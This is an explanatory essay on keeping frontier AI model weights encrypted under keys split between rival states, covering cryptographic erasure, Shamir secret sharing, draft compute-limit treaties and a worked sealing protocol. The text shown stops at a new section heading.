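# Keeping frontier model weights encrypted under keys split between rivals

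## Model weights, encryption and what destroying a key does

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one part of a neural network acts on another, and training is the long computation that finds useful values for the weights. Anyone who has the file has the model. This is a problem for a kind of international agreement that some researchers now advocate, in which states ban training AI models beyond a set amount of computation. By itself, such a ban would not affect models that developers had already trained past the limit when the states signed, and whose weights are still stored.

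Frontier model weights can be stored only in encrypted form, with the decryption key split among parties that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. If the parties later want the model gone, they can destroy pieces of the key and leave the encrypted file in place. A major weakness is that any unencrypted copies made earlier remain readable.

### The file and the chips that run it

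The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, which fills 51.8 gibibytes at two bytes per weight and 28.8 at one. The same arithmetic holds for the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion weights and takes up 958.52 gigabytes, as measured by the programmer Simon Willison (2025, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Kimi K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion weights in a download of only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The file grew more slowly than the model because Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, which take up half a byte each (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card).

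Barnett (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *The Closing Window*, puts the top open models at around 1 terabyte. K3 is about 50% larger but still fits on a two-terabyte consumer drive. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose file sizes, so open models are the best guide to the size of closed ones.

A file of model weights has no built-in protection against copying. Sending K3 over a one-gigabit office line would take about three and a half hours and would leave the original unchanged.

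Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, but far less than training it. In training, the developer processes an enormous quantity of text through the network and repeatedly calculates how to adjust every weight. To run the finished model, an operator mainly needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. Barnett roughly estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while running it takes a single cluster of "only a few." K3 needs somewhat more than a few. Users discussing hardware on Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, made some arithmetic errors before settling on about 22 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost $550,000 to $660,000 new. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, presumably to serve many users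 at once. Even 64 is under one percent of Barnett's lower figure for training.

People who draft limits on training measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. FLOP counts the total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote a speed in operations per second. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations per second for a hundred days, would do about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a ceiling on the total FLOP used in a training run. In the regime that Barnett describes, states ban training runs above the ceiling, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check on one another. A model trained past the ceiling has over-threshold weights.

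Inspectors may be able to enforce a ceiling on training because a big run uses thousands of chips in one place. They lose that advantage once the run ends, because the weights file need not record how many FLOP went into it, can be copied without any training compute, and runs on a rack or two of chips. Barnett concludes that avoiding the training of dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards, since containment would require finding and monitoring even small clusters.

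### What erasing 32 bytes does to a terabyte

To encrypt a file, a computer combines the readable version (the plaintext) with a secret number (the key) to produce scrambled data (the ciphertext) of about the same size. Anyone with the key can reverse the process, but without it the output of a good cipher looks like random noise. The key that encrypts the weights themselves is called the data key. A typical modern data key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is about as much text as a street address. The weights file is some 31 billion times larger.

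The only general way to read the ciphertext without the key is to guess, and a 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. Wiping the last copy of the 32-byte key therefore in effect wipes the terabyte it encrypts, including copies that nobody remembers and copies in a rival's hands. This is called cryptographic erasure. The ciphertext survives, but there is no longer any practical way to read it. That is enough to count as sanitization under a draft for the US standards agency NIST. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines the term as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

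Even with a sound cipher and an unpredictable key, destroying the key makes the weights unrecoverable only if no copy of the key or plaintext copy of the weights survives anywhere. A plaintext copy is one that a person can read and run without a key.

Both conditions are surprisingly easy to break, as the early literature shows. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) describes a way for computer users to remove a file from every backup tape that holds it. Operators made new tapes on a schedule and kept the old ones forever, in a cellar or off site, so erasing the file from each tape was impractical. Boneh and Lipton had the system encrypt each file under a random key before writing it to tape. To remove the file, the system deletes the key, and from then on nobody, including the file's owner, can read the taped copy. They presented this as a new use of cryptography, to erase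 information instead of protecting it. Because the tapes would be kept for years, they also recommended longer keys than were usual at the time, suggesting 224 bits. Sealed weights would need long keys for the same reason.

Most of Boneh and Lipton's paper deals with the keys. If a disk crashes and the keys are lost with it, every tape is useless, so the operator has to back up the keys too. But an operator who writes a key to tape in readable form can never erase it from the system. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypted the list of keys under a master key, changed the master key at every backup, and kept it off the tapes. The operator could write the new master key on paper or a floppy disk and destroy the old one.

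The scheme works, with some instructive gaps:

- When a user revokes a file, its key lingers in the latest backup of the key list until the next backup replaces the master key. With daily backups that can take up to 24 hours.
- An operator who wants to shorten the key list can move old keys out to tape, unencrypted. After that nobody can revoke the files they belong to.
- A user who moves or copies a protected file gets a new file that the system does not encrypt, so a readable version can end up on tape.

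The first two violate the key condition, while the third, which requires only copying a file, violates the plaintext condition.

That October, Tim May argued on the Cypherpunks mailing list that the idea only moved the problem, because keys are data too. He offered to bet that many internet providers would keep backups of the disk that held the keys. Adam Back (1996) replied in *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* that a provider could encrypt each customer's backups so that only the customer held the secret needed to read them, leaving the provider with nothing to keep or hand over.

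May had a point, but a 32-byte key is easier to guard than a terabyte of data because it can stay inside one guarded device for its whole life, which a terabyte in daily use cannot. It is also easier to steal, because a person can copy it onto a scrap of paper in a minute. Back's reply suggests a solution for rival states: giving the key to somebody whose interests differ from those of the party holding the data.

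Like Boneh and Lipton, Radia Perlman, a computer scientist then at Sun Microsystems, began with the problem that deleted data can survive on backup media, in the disk space that a computer uses as overflow memory, or as traces that a forensic examiner can recover. The obvious remedy is to store the data encrypted and delete the key (Perlman (2005), in *The Ephemerizer*). In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, she wrote that the hard part is managing the keys, which somebody has to keep reliably for a while and then destroy in every copy. These two requirements conflict, because a state that hopes to get its model back one day will want spare copies of its key material, and it must later destroy each one and convince its rival that it has done so.

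### Deleting, sequestering and sealing

Strictly speaking, deletion leaves no copy of the weights in any form. Sequestration is weaker because the weights still exist but nobody uses them, perhaps because the drives are kept unplugged in a guarded room. This makes it politically appealing, since a developer that paid for a huge training run, or a government that expects the agreement to collapse in five years, can keep the weights while giving up their use.

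Sealing is a form of sequestration in which the parties encrypt the weights and split the data key, so that each holds a key share that is useless without enough of the others. To unseal the weights, the holders combine enough shares to decrypt them. The parties can also destroy shares later, which comes very near to deleting the weights without touching the drives. This works only if the key can no longer be recovered and no plaintext copy of the weights remains.

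A rival cannot confirm that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. Inspectors can watch a technician shred a drive, but this shows only that the weights are no longer on that drive. Another copy could be in the next building or could have been sent over the network months earlier, and the weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem" and argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even if they have all been deleted. Surveillance that begins after training cannot settle the matter, because somebody may have taken the weights out before it began.

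Splitting the key changes who controls the encrypted copy of the weights, but it does not solve that problem. If two states each hold one share and decryption needs both, neither can decrypt the copy alone, so neither has to rely on the other's promise not to. Destruction also becomes considerably easier to trust. A state that wants the copy made permanently unreadable can destroy its own share, without having to verify that the other state destroyed its share too. This works only if nobody kept the whole key from before the split, and it does not affect unencrypted copies of the weights.

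Key splitting is older than the practice of erasing data by destroying its key. George Blakley published a method in June 1979, and Adi Shamir published another that November. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead used simple algebra to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. This is now usually called a k-of-n scheme. Boneh and Lipton proposed that a site use such a scheme to spread its master key over several storage servers, so that a few dishonest servers could not make old tapes readable again.

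Shamir recommended such schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate, which describes the parties to an AI agreement well. He also saw that if every holder's piece is necessary, each holder has a veto and the group may be unable to act. The veto is partly the purpose of sealing weights this way, since the parties want reopening to be hard. But a holder can exercise it by accident. In the two-state case, a fire that destroys one state's only share deletes the sealed model for both. Adding holders and requiring only some of the shares for decryption protects against such accidents but makes deliberate erasure harder. If any three of five shares can recover the key, three holders must destroy theirs to erase the model, and each must trust that the other two have done so.

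## What draft AI agreements say about weights that already exist

The most detailed draft agreement on limiting AI training does not require existing weights to be deleted, encrypted or held under a split key. Owners of models trained before the agreement could keep the weights and go on running them. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles and regulates chips, training runs and research. It was written for a coalition led by the United States and China by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

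### The MIRI draft

States that sign would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as "post-training", which states would ban above 10^23 FLOP. A company could keep adjusting an old model in small ways but could not use it as the base for a large new run. The limit applies to each run, and the text has no explicit rule for adding runs together, though inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP.

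Many existing models are above the threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold as of mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 at about 30, the first of which was GPT-4. Both counts are over a year old, and the current numbers are almost certainly higher.

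Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for letting people run existing models. Many of these models have published weights, so states cannot stop their use, but states can stop large modifications. There are also legitimate reasons to keep running services such as current versions of ChatGPT, and countries have more reason to join an agreement if they can keep using their chips. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer.

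That judgement may not last. Scher and colleagues accept that if somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, states would have to control inference (the running of a finished model) as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. Old models can also get better without any training. In their notes on model testing, Scher and colleagues mention that somebody might discover a prompting method that makes an old model do much better on a critical evaluation. The coalition's technical body would watch for this, but it could mainly revise the limits on training, chips and research, which would restrain a model that people already have only indirectly.

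The chip rules limit old models somewhat. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2, at about 959 gigabytes, fits, so its owner could run it without monitoring. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, does not fit unless somebody compresses it further. The definition includes memory to prevent covert training spread across many small clusters, so the limit on old models looks like a side benefit.

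Under the MIRI draft, a party may not destroy even a broken AI chip without oversight, and the technical body must receive a destruction certificate. The draft has no similar rule for weights files. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. That treaty named the ships its signatories had to scrap, but the MIRI draft does not require states to destroy what exceeds its limit.

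For training runs that need approval, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, including the final one, which puts another unencrypted copy in another building. In the early stages of cooperation, the United States and China would exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems that explicitly exclude the weights. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help certify that it will be unable to deploy systems above the thresholds. It would do this by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and it could presumably keep its weight files.

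The closest proposal to a split key is in Scher and colleagues' notes on withdrawal, which list ways to make leaving harder. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or new chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several parties. With the locks, the other parties could disable a departing state's hardware by withholding approval. Scher and colleagues left both ideas out of the articles. Sealing would apply the same kind of veto to the weights.

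### Other drafts and verification plans

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits as the MIRI draft. It lets a 15-member council decide most matters by majority, whereas the MIRI draft requires the United States and China to agree on everything. If weights were sealed, two states with vetoes would naturally hold one key share each, and decryption would require both. The council could instead give every member a share and require, say, ten of the fifteen.

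*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements and their verification. Four set a compute threshold: MIRI's, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule on further training |
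|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence for changes that increase capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | none listed |

An agreement's ceiling largely determines how many existing models negotiators have to deal with. By MIRI's 2025 figures, about 30 models would have exceeded Al Ramiah's ceiling, and 50 to 100 would have exceeded MIRI's own. The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is a thousand times MIRI's, so fewer existing models would exceed it. *A Narrow Path* also has a rule on modifications that doesn't depend on FLOP, which makes it harder to get around with many small training runs. But the rule would not cover storing an old model or running it unchanged.

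Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the measures in the eight proposals by purpose. Some prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, some track new chips, and some look for hidden ones. None of their categories covers the storage, encryption or deletion of weights. This is weak evidence that any single proposal lacks a clause on weights, because the paper is about enforcement through hardware and might not list one.

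Their findings on hidden chips are more relevant to old models. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility with 100 H100s, enough to run K3, fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. If states later decided that certain old models were too dangerous to run, inspectors looking for hardware would have to find such containers, so the parties would need some control over the weights themselves.

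AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan by hardlyworking1, both countries would pause new training runs, probably with a check that chips are only doing inference. Such a check would let existing models keep running. After the pause, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. States would keep progress reversible by threatening to destroy computing hardware, which the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

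*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping chip clusters every few minutes during a slowdown to delete covert checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer secretly saves during training. A model finished earlier and stored elsewhere would survive. The author knows of no working prototype that meets the proposal's thresholds.

### Reasons to delete old models or keep them

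Scher and colleagues would prefer that no one train a dangerous model. They argue that no one can reliably predict when a training run will produce dangerous abilities, so states should set a conservative limit on training before that happens. Such a limit would not address models that already exist.

If existing weights are deleted, thieves cannot steal them and a later government cannot reverse the decision. The usual objection, which Barnett makes, is that an owner cannot prove every copy is gone. Deletion also puts honest states at a disadvantage, since a state that hides a copy still has the model.

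American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The order gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had built from the pictures, and to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A 2022 settlement in federal court required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from data it had collected from children.

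These orders rely on the company to certify its own compliance. That is tolerable within one legal system because the FTC can demand records, former employees can report a hidden copy, and a court can punish whoever lied. A government that hid a copy from a rival would face none of these checks at home, and officials who disclosed it might go to prison. A secret copy of a frontier model could also be a military advantage, which is a more serious matter than the privacy violation of secretly keeping Everalbum's face recognizer.

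Some developers want to keep old models for reasons that have little to do with arms control. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It cited users who value particular models, research on older systems, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Keeping a few terabytes in commercial cloud storage costs a few hundred dollars a year, or perhaps $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies.

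A proposal known as proof of retention would let outsiders check whether a company keeps such a promise. When the company archives a model, it registers a short mathematical fingerprint of the weights file. At regular intervals afterward, it publishes a proof that it still has a file matching the fingerprint, without sending the file or revealing its contents.

Cryptographic methods for checking that a company still holds a file already exist. In one common design, a checker picks a few hundred blocks of the file at random, and the company must answer with a calculation that it can do only if it holds those blocks. If the company had lost 1% of the file, each block picked would have a 99% chance of being intact. The chance that 460 blocks were all intact would be 0.99^460, or about 1%, so the checker would detect the loss about 99% of the time without having to download a terabyte of weights.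 The checker must pick new blocks each time, because otherwise the company could save its old answers and delete the file.

A company could register a file full of zeros and pass the checks by storing it, so an auditor would have to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to the real model. More importantly for an AI agreement, the proof shows that one copy exists but can't show that there are no others. The method would still be useful for sealed weights, because the checks work just as well on an encrypted file. A state could confirm that its rival had not lost or damaged the ciphertext without anyone using a key.

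### Sealing as a hedge against collapse

The best reason to seal a model instead of deleting it is that the parties can later recover it without training it again, or still delete it. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to last until researchers have solved the main safety problems, potentially for decades, and the parties might then want their old models back.

The agreement might also fail. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited duration. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty. A state that expects an AI agreement to fail in a similar way might see sealed weights as insurance. Their value as insurance depends on how much faster the state could unseal its model than train a replacement.

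Unsealing is fast once the holders have delivered enough shares. At two gigabytes per second, a server would decrypt K3 in 13 minutes. Even if an operator then had to move the weights over an ordinary office line, the model could be running within a day, provided the chips were ready.

Retraining time depends on how many chips the state still has. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, at realistic but optimistic settings, would need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would train a 10^25 FLOP model in about 12 days and a 10^26 FLOP model in about four months. With 100,000 chips, the larger model would take about 12 days. A real project would take longer, because these times leave out data preparation, failed runs and the later stages of training. Still, a state with its data centres intact would save weeks or months, not years, by unsealing its old weights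 instead of retraining.

A state without large clusters can run a model far more easily than it can train one. Sixteen H100s could run a K2-sized model immediately, but they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP of training and twenty years to reach 10^25. Sealed weights are therefore most useful to a state that has lost its chips, as a state leaving under the MIRI draft's withdrawal clause would have. If such a state could unseal its model as it left, that would defeat much of the clause's purpose.

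Sealed weights may also lose value with age. Scher and colleagues cite estimates from past trends suggesting that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft permits with approval, could match a sealed 10^26 FLOP model after a little over four years. The draft bans research into more efficient training partly to prevent this, so sealed weights keep their value as a hedge only while that ban holds.

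The bigger difficulty is that, under a two-way split, a state that wants its model back needs a key share from the rival it has just fallen out with. The side with the weaker model would have good reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months. Unsealing both countries' models would restore that lead, while retraining would favour whichever country had more working chips. A two-way split also gives no protection against a rival that cheated by keeping a plaintext copy, since that rival can run its own model and withhold its share of the key to the other side's.

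A two-way split works as a hedge only if the parties end the agreement on good terms. They could give shares to neutral countries, with instructions to release them if either side withdraws or if inspectors find a hidden copy. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft would leave time for this. But a state that could recover its model just by announcing its withdrawal would have less reason to stay, and the neutral holders would have to decide, under pressure from both sides, whether an accusation of cheating was true.

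## A worked design for sealing a one-terabyte model

A neutral country that holds a key share might be able to stop a rival from unsealing a model, or to help it do so against the other side's wishes, depending on how the parties split the key. In the following hypothetical protocol, an American developer has a one-terabyte model (10^12 bytes) trained above the compute limit, and the United States and China have agreed to seal it. China would seal its own models in the same way. The sealing happens at a key ceremony, a scripted event at which witnesses from both sides watch every step.

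1. American engineers load the weights onto a machine that both sides have inspected, in a guarded room with no network connection.
2. The machine runs tests that would expose a weaker model or a file of random numbers.
3. The machine computes a hash of the weights, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. Both delegations write it down.
4. Each delegation supplies a random number. The machine combines the two into a data key and encrypts the weights with it.
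5. The machine splits the data key and hands each holder a share.
6. The holders feed enough shares back in to recover the key, and the machine decrypts part of the file as a rehearsal.
7. Technicians wipe or destroy the machine in front of both delegations.

The encrypted file can stay in the United States. China's share of the key gives it a veto, so it doesn't need a copy of the file. Without a copy, it could not run the model even if it stole every American share of the key.

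### Whose machine does the sealing

During the ceremony one machine holds both the weights and the whole data key, so anyone who has tampered with it could steal both. Inspection cannot rule out tampering. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, addresses the same problem in checking what a rival's data centres compute. It treats any processing chip that a state did not make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspectors have examined it. Cankaya proposes that several small computers from different supply chains repeat each calculation and compare results inside an isolated room. Guards would control who enters, and sensors would raise an alarm if the equipment gave off suspicious radio or acoustic signals.

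At a sealing ceremony, an American computer and a Chinese computer could each hash the weights. If the hashes match, neither state could have faked the result alone. But the Chinese computer will have read the American weights, so the United States could not let it leave the room intact.

It may be simplest to destroy all the test hardware. Testing a one-terabyte model takes about 16 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $400,000 to $480,000 new, a small sum next to the cost of training a frontier model. Destroying it all avoids an argument about whether a wipe worked on a chip that one side doesn't trust. The MIRI draft requires oversight when a party destroys AI chips, and the two delegations would already be there to provide it.

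Two of Cankaya's warnings apply here. First, an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the set-up, so the ceremony needs several independent defences that the attacker would have to beat all at once. Second, a failed hash comparison might mean cheating or just a memory error. If the Americans treat every mismatch as a malfunction, a cheat has a ready excuse, but if they treat every one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties should therefore agree beforehand how to respond to a mismatch, perhaps with a repeat run, then a run on fresh machines, then a fuller investigation.

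### Showing that the file is the declared model

The easiest fraud is to seal junk, such as a terabyte of random numbers, instead of the model. Encrypted weights look like noise, so nobody could tell the difference after the ceremony.

A short test rules out random numbers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random weights would give the correct one about a 1-in-100,000 chance, while a good model might average around one in ten on ordinary text.

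The developer could cheat more effectively by substituting a weaker model, such as an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model padded out to a terabyte, and keeping the real one. If the developer had already offered the model to the public, Chinese inspectors could bring thousands of its past answers and check whether the model in the room gives the same ones. They should set it to pick the most likely token every time and allow for small rounding differences between chips. If nobody outside the company had used the model, they would have little to compare it with except training records and the developer's own test scores.

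An earlier hash would help a lot. Cankaya thinks states might agree on a rule that developers register a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint during and after training, without revealing the weights. Inspectors could then compare the hash from the ceremony with the registered one. This would not work for models finished before such a rule took effect, which are the ones that most need sealing.

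The tests must also run on the same file that the machine encrypts. If the machine reads the weights from a drive once for the tests and again for encryption, somebody could swap the file between the two reads. The machine should hash the weights before the tests and again as it encrypts them, and the delegations should check that the two hashes match.

The recorded hash would let inspectors recognise an exact copy, even years later. But a developer that meant to keep a copy could change one weight very slightly, which would change the file's hash and leave the model just as capable.

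### Encrypting the file in at least fifteen chunks

The protocol uses AES-256-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a widely used cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, and 256 is the key length in bits. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a way of applying AES to a file longer than one block. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) gives the American standard for GCM.

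GCM uses AES to encrypt a series of counter values rather than the weights themselves. This produces a stream of bits that look random. GCM combines each bit of the stream with a bit of the file using XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying the same stream again recovers the file.

Each counter value has two parts, normally a 96-bit nonce (a number that the machine uses only once) and a 32-bit counter. The counter has 2^32 possible values, of which GCM leaves one unused and reserves another for an integrity check. Each remaining value covers 16 bytes, so one nonce can protect at most 64 gibibytes less 32 bytes, or about 68.7 gigabytes. The machine must therefore cut a one-terabyte file into at least 15 chunks and give each its own nonce. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least 23. Smaller chunks are more practical because a damaged spot on the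 drive would spoil less data. If each chunk were one gibibyte, a terabyte would need 932.

If two chunks are encrypted with the same key and nonce, they get the same stream. Anyone who XORs the two encrypted chunks then cancels the stream out and gets the XOR of two pieces of the weights. The repeat may also let an attacker forge chunks. Dworkin calls the rule against repeats almost as important as keeping the key secret and caps the chance of a repeat at 2^−32. The sealing machine can easily meet this limit by using the data key for only one file and using each chunk's number as its nonce.

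GCM also produces an authentication tag for each chunk, a checksum of up to 16 bytes that depends on the key. If anyone alters the chunk, decryption fails. The tag can cover unencrypted information too, which lets the parties bind the ciphertext to the declared model. With every chunk, the machine would include the model's name, the hash of the weights, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks. If somebody then moved chunk 3 to position 7, or substituted a chunk from another model, the tags would not match.

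Anyone who has the data key can make new chunks with valid tags, so the tags only guard against people without it. GCM also does not tie a ciphertext to one key. Someone who chooses two keys in advance can build a ciphertext that passes the check under both and decrypts to different data under each. Each delegation should therefore also record a hash of the full ciphertext and a hash of the data key. The key is random and 256 bits long, so its hash gives an attacker no practical help in finding it.

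The chunk limit may eventually go away. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with a 64-bit counter, which would cover far more than a terabyte under one nonce. In June the revision had not yet reached a first draft.

### Splitting the data key

Shamir built his scheme on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, the person or program that splits the secret, picks a random slope, say 3, and computes f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so the dealer divides each result by 17 and keeps the remainder. The first holder gets f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13, and the third f(3) = 16. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0.

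Any two holders can work back to it:

- The first and second see a rise of 3 over one step, so the line was at 10 − 3 = 7 one step earlier.
- The second and third also see a rise of 3, and two steps back from 13 is 7.
- The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is again 3 per step.

A fourth holder would get f(4) = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. The rise from the third holder's 16 is 2 − 16 = −14, which is 3 modulo 17. Going back three steps of 3 from 16 gives 7 again.

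One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder has only the share 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10. If it were 12, the slope would have to be 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. With ordinary positive whole numbers instead of modular arithmetic, the first holder would know that the secret was no more than 10.

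For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term, and for a threshold of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1. A real data key needs a prime slightly larger than 2^256 in place of 17. Each share is then about as long as the key, short enough to write on a card.

### Dishonest dealers and dishonest holders

Shamir's basic scheme works if the dealer makes the shares correctly and then erases the secret, and if holders hand over their real shares. Rival states can't count on any of that, but cryptographers later developed extensions for each kind of cheating.

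**Verifiable sharing** catches a dealer that hands out bad shares. Suppose a tampered machine gives the second holder 12 instead of 13. Without this check, nobody notices until the unsealing, perhaps ten years later, when the first two holders compute 8 instead of 7 and can't decrypt the model. The rehearsal in step 6 would also catch the error if it tried enough combinations of holders.

Paul Feldman published a more thorough check in 1987. The dealer publishes disguised versions of the secret and the slope, here 8^7 = 72 and 8^3 = 100, both modulo 103. (The number 8 works because its powers modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares.) The second holder can test a share of 13 by computing 8^13, which is 30, and comparing it with 72 × 100², which is also 30. A false share of 12 gives 81, so the holder knows that something is wrong.

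The same check exposes a holder who lies during unsealing. Without it, the second holder could wait for the first to reveal 10 and then submit 14 instead of 13. Everyone else would compute 6, while the second holder could compute the correct secret, 7. This is a serious danger if the liar can get the ciphertext.

Feldman's method is risky for long-lived seals because a large quantum computer could recover the secret from the published values without any shares. With numbers as small as these, anyone can find the exponent that gives 72 by trying all 17 possibilities. An ordinary computer can't find the exponent when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. To guard against quantum computers, the parties could keep those values inside the guarded archive or use a version of the method that hides the secret more completely.

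**Joint key generation** removes the dealer, who could otherwise keep a copy of the key. Each of the three holders picks a secret line, for example 2 + 5x, 4 + 9x and 1 + 6x. It sends every other holder the height of its line at that holder's position. Each holder then adds the heights it receives to the height of its own line at its own position. The first holder adds 7, 13 and 7 to get 27, which is 10 modulo 17. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. These are shares of the sum of the three lines, 7 + 3x, but no single holder learns the key, 7.

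As long as one holder picks its numbers at random, nobody can predict the result. The holders should first exchange hashes of their choices, so that the last one to reveal its numbers cannot adjust them after seeing the others. The fourth step of the ceremony uses a simpler version, in which both states contribute to the data key but the machine still holds the whole key. Neither state should leave the randomness to the other. In 2014 NIST dropped a random-number generator from its guidance after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it.

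**Periodic refresh** protects against a thief who steals one share this year and another next year. Shamir pointed out that a dealer can change every share without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term. In the example, the holders add 5x to the line, which becomes 7 + 8x, and their shares change to 15, 6 and 14. A thief with the old 10 and the new 6 would compute 14 instead of the secret, 7.

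Every refresh also leaves a set of old shares, any two of which still recover 7. The holders have to destroy them each time, and a rival has no easy way to check that they did. If the parties may one day want to erase the seal, frequent refreshing could do more harm than good.

**Threshold decryption** prevents anyone from copying the key when the holders use their shares. Shamir imagined a machine that would sign company cheques by reading three executives' cards, briefly rebuilding the signing key and then destroying it. The machine could copy the key before destroying it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the alternative, in which the parties carry out the operation together "without combining the private/secret key in any single place".

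The small numbers from Feldman's check show how this can work, with all arithmetic modulo 103. Suppose the public key is 72 and the matching private key is 7. To lock a number, a sender picks a random exponent, say 2, multiplies the number by 72² = 34, and sends the result with 8² = 64. Anyone who can compute 64^7 gets 34 and can unlock the number. The first holder computes 64^10 = 100 and the second computes 64^13 = 76. Squaring the 100 and dividing by the 76 gives 34, because 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. The holders can therefore unlock the number together without revealing their shares or rebuilding the private key.

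This is useful when one private key protects several models, because the holders can then open one without giving anyone the means to open the rest. It matters less for a single sealed model, because once the holders have decrypted the weights, a thief would rather have the weights than the key.

### Blocking a seal and erasing it

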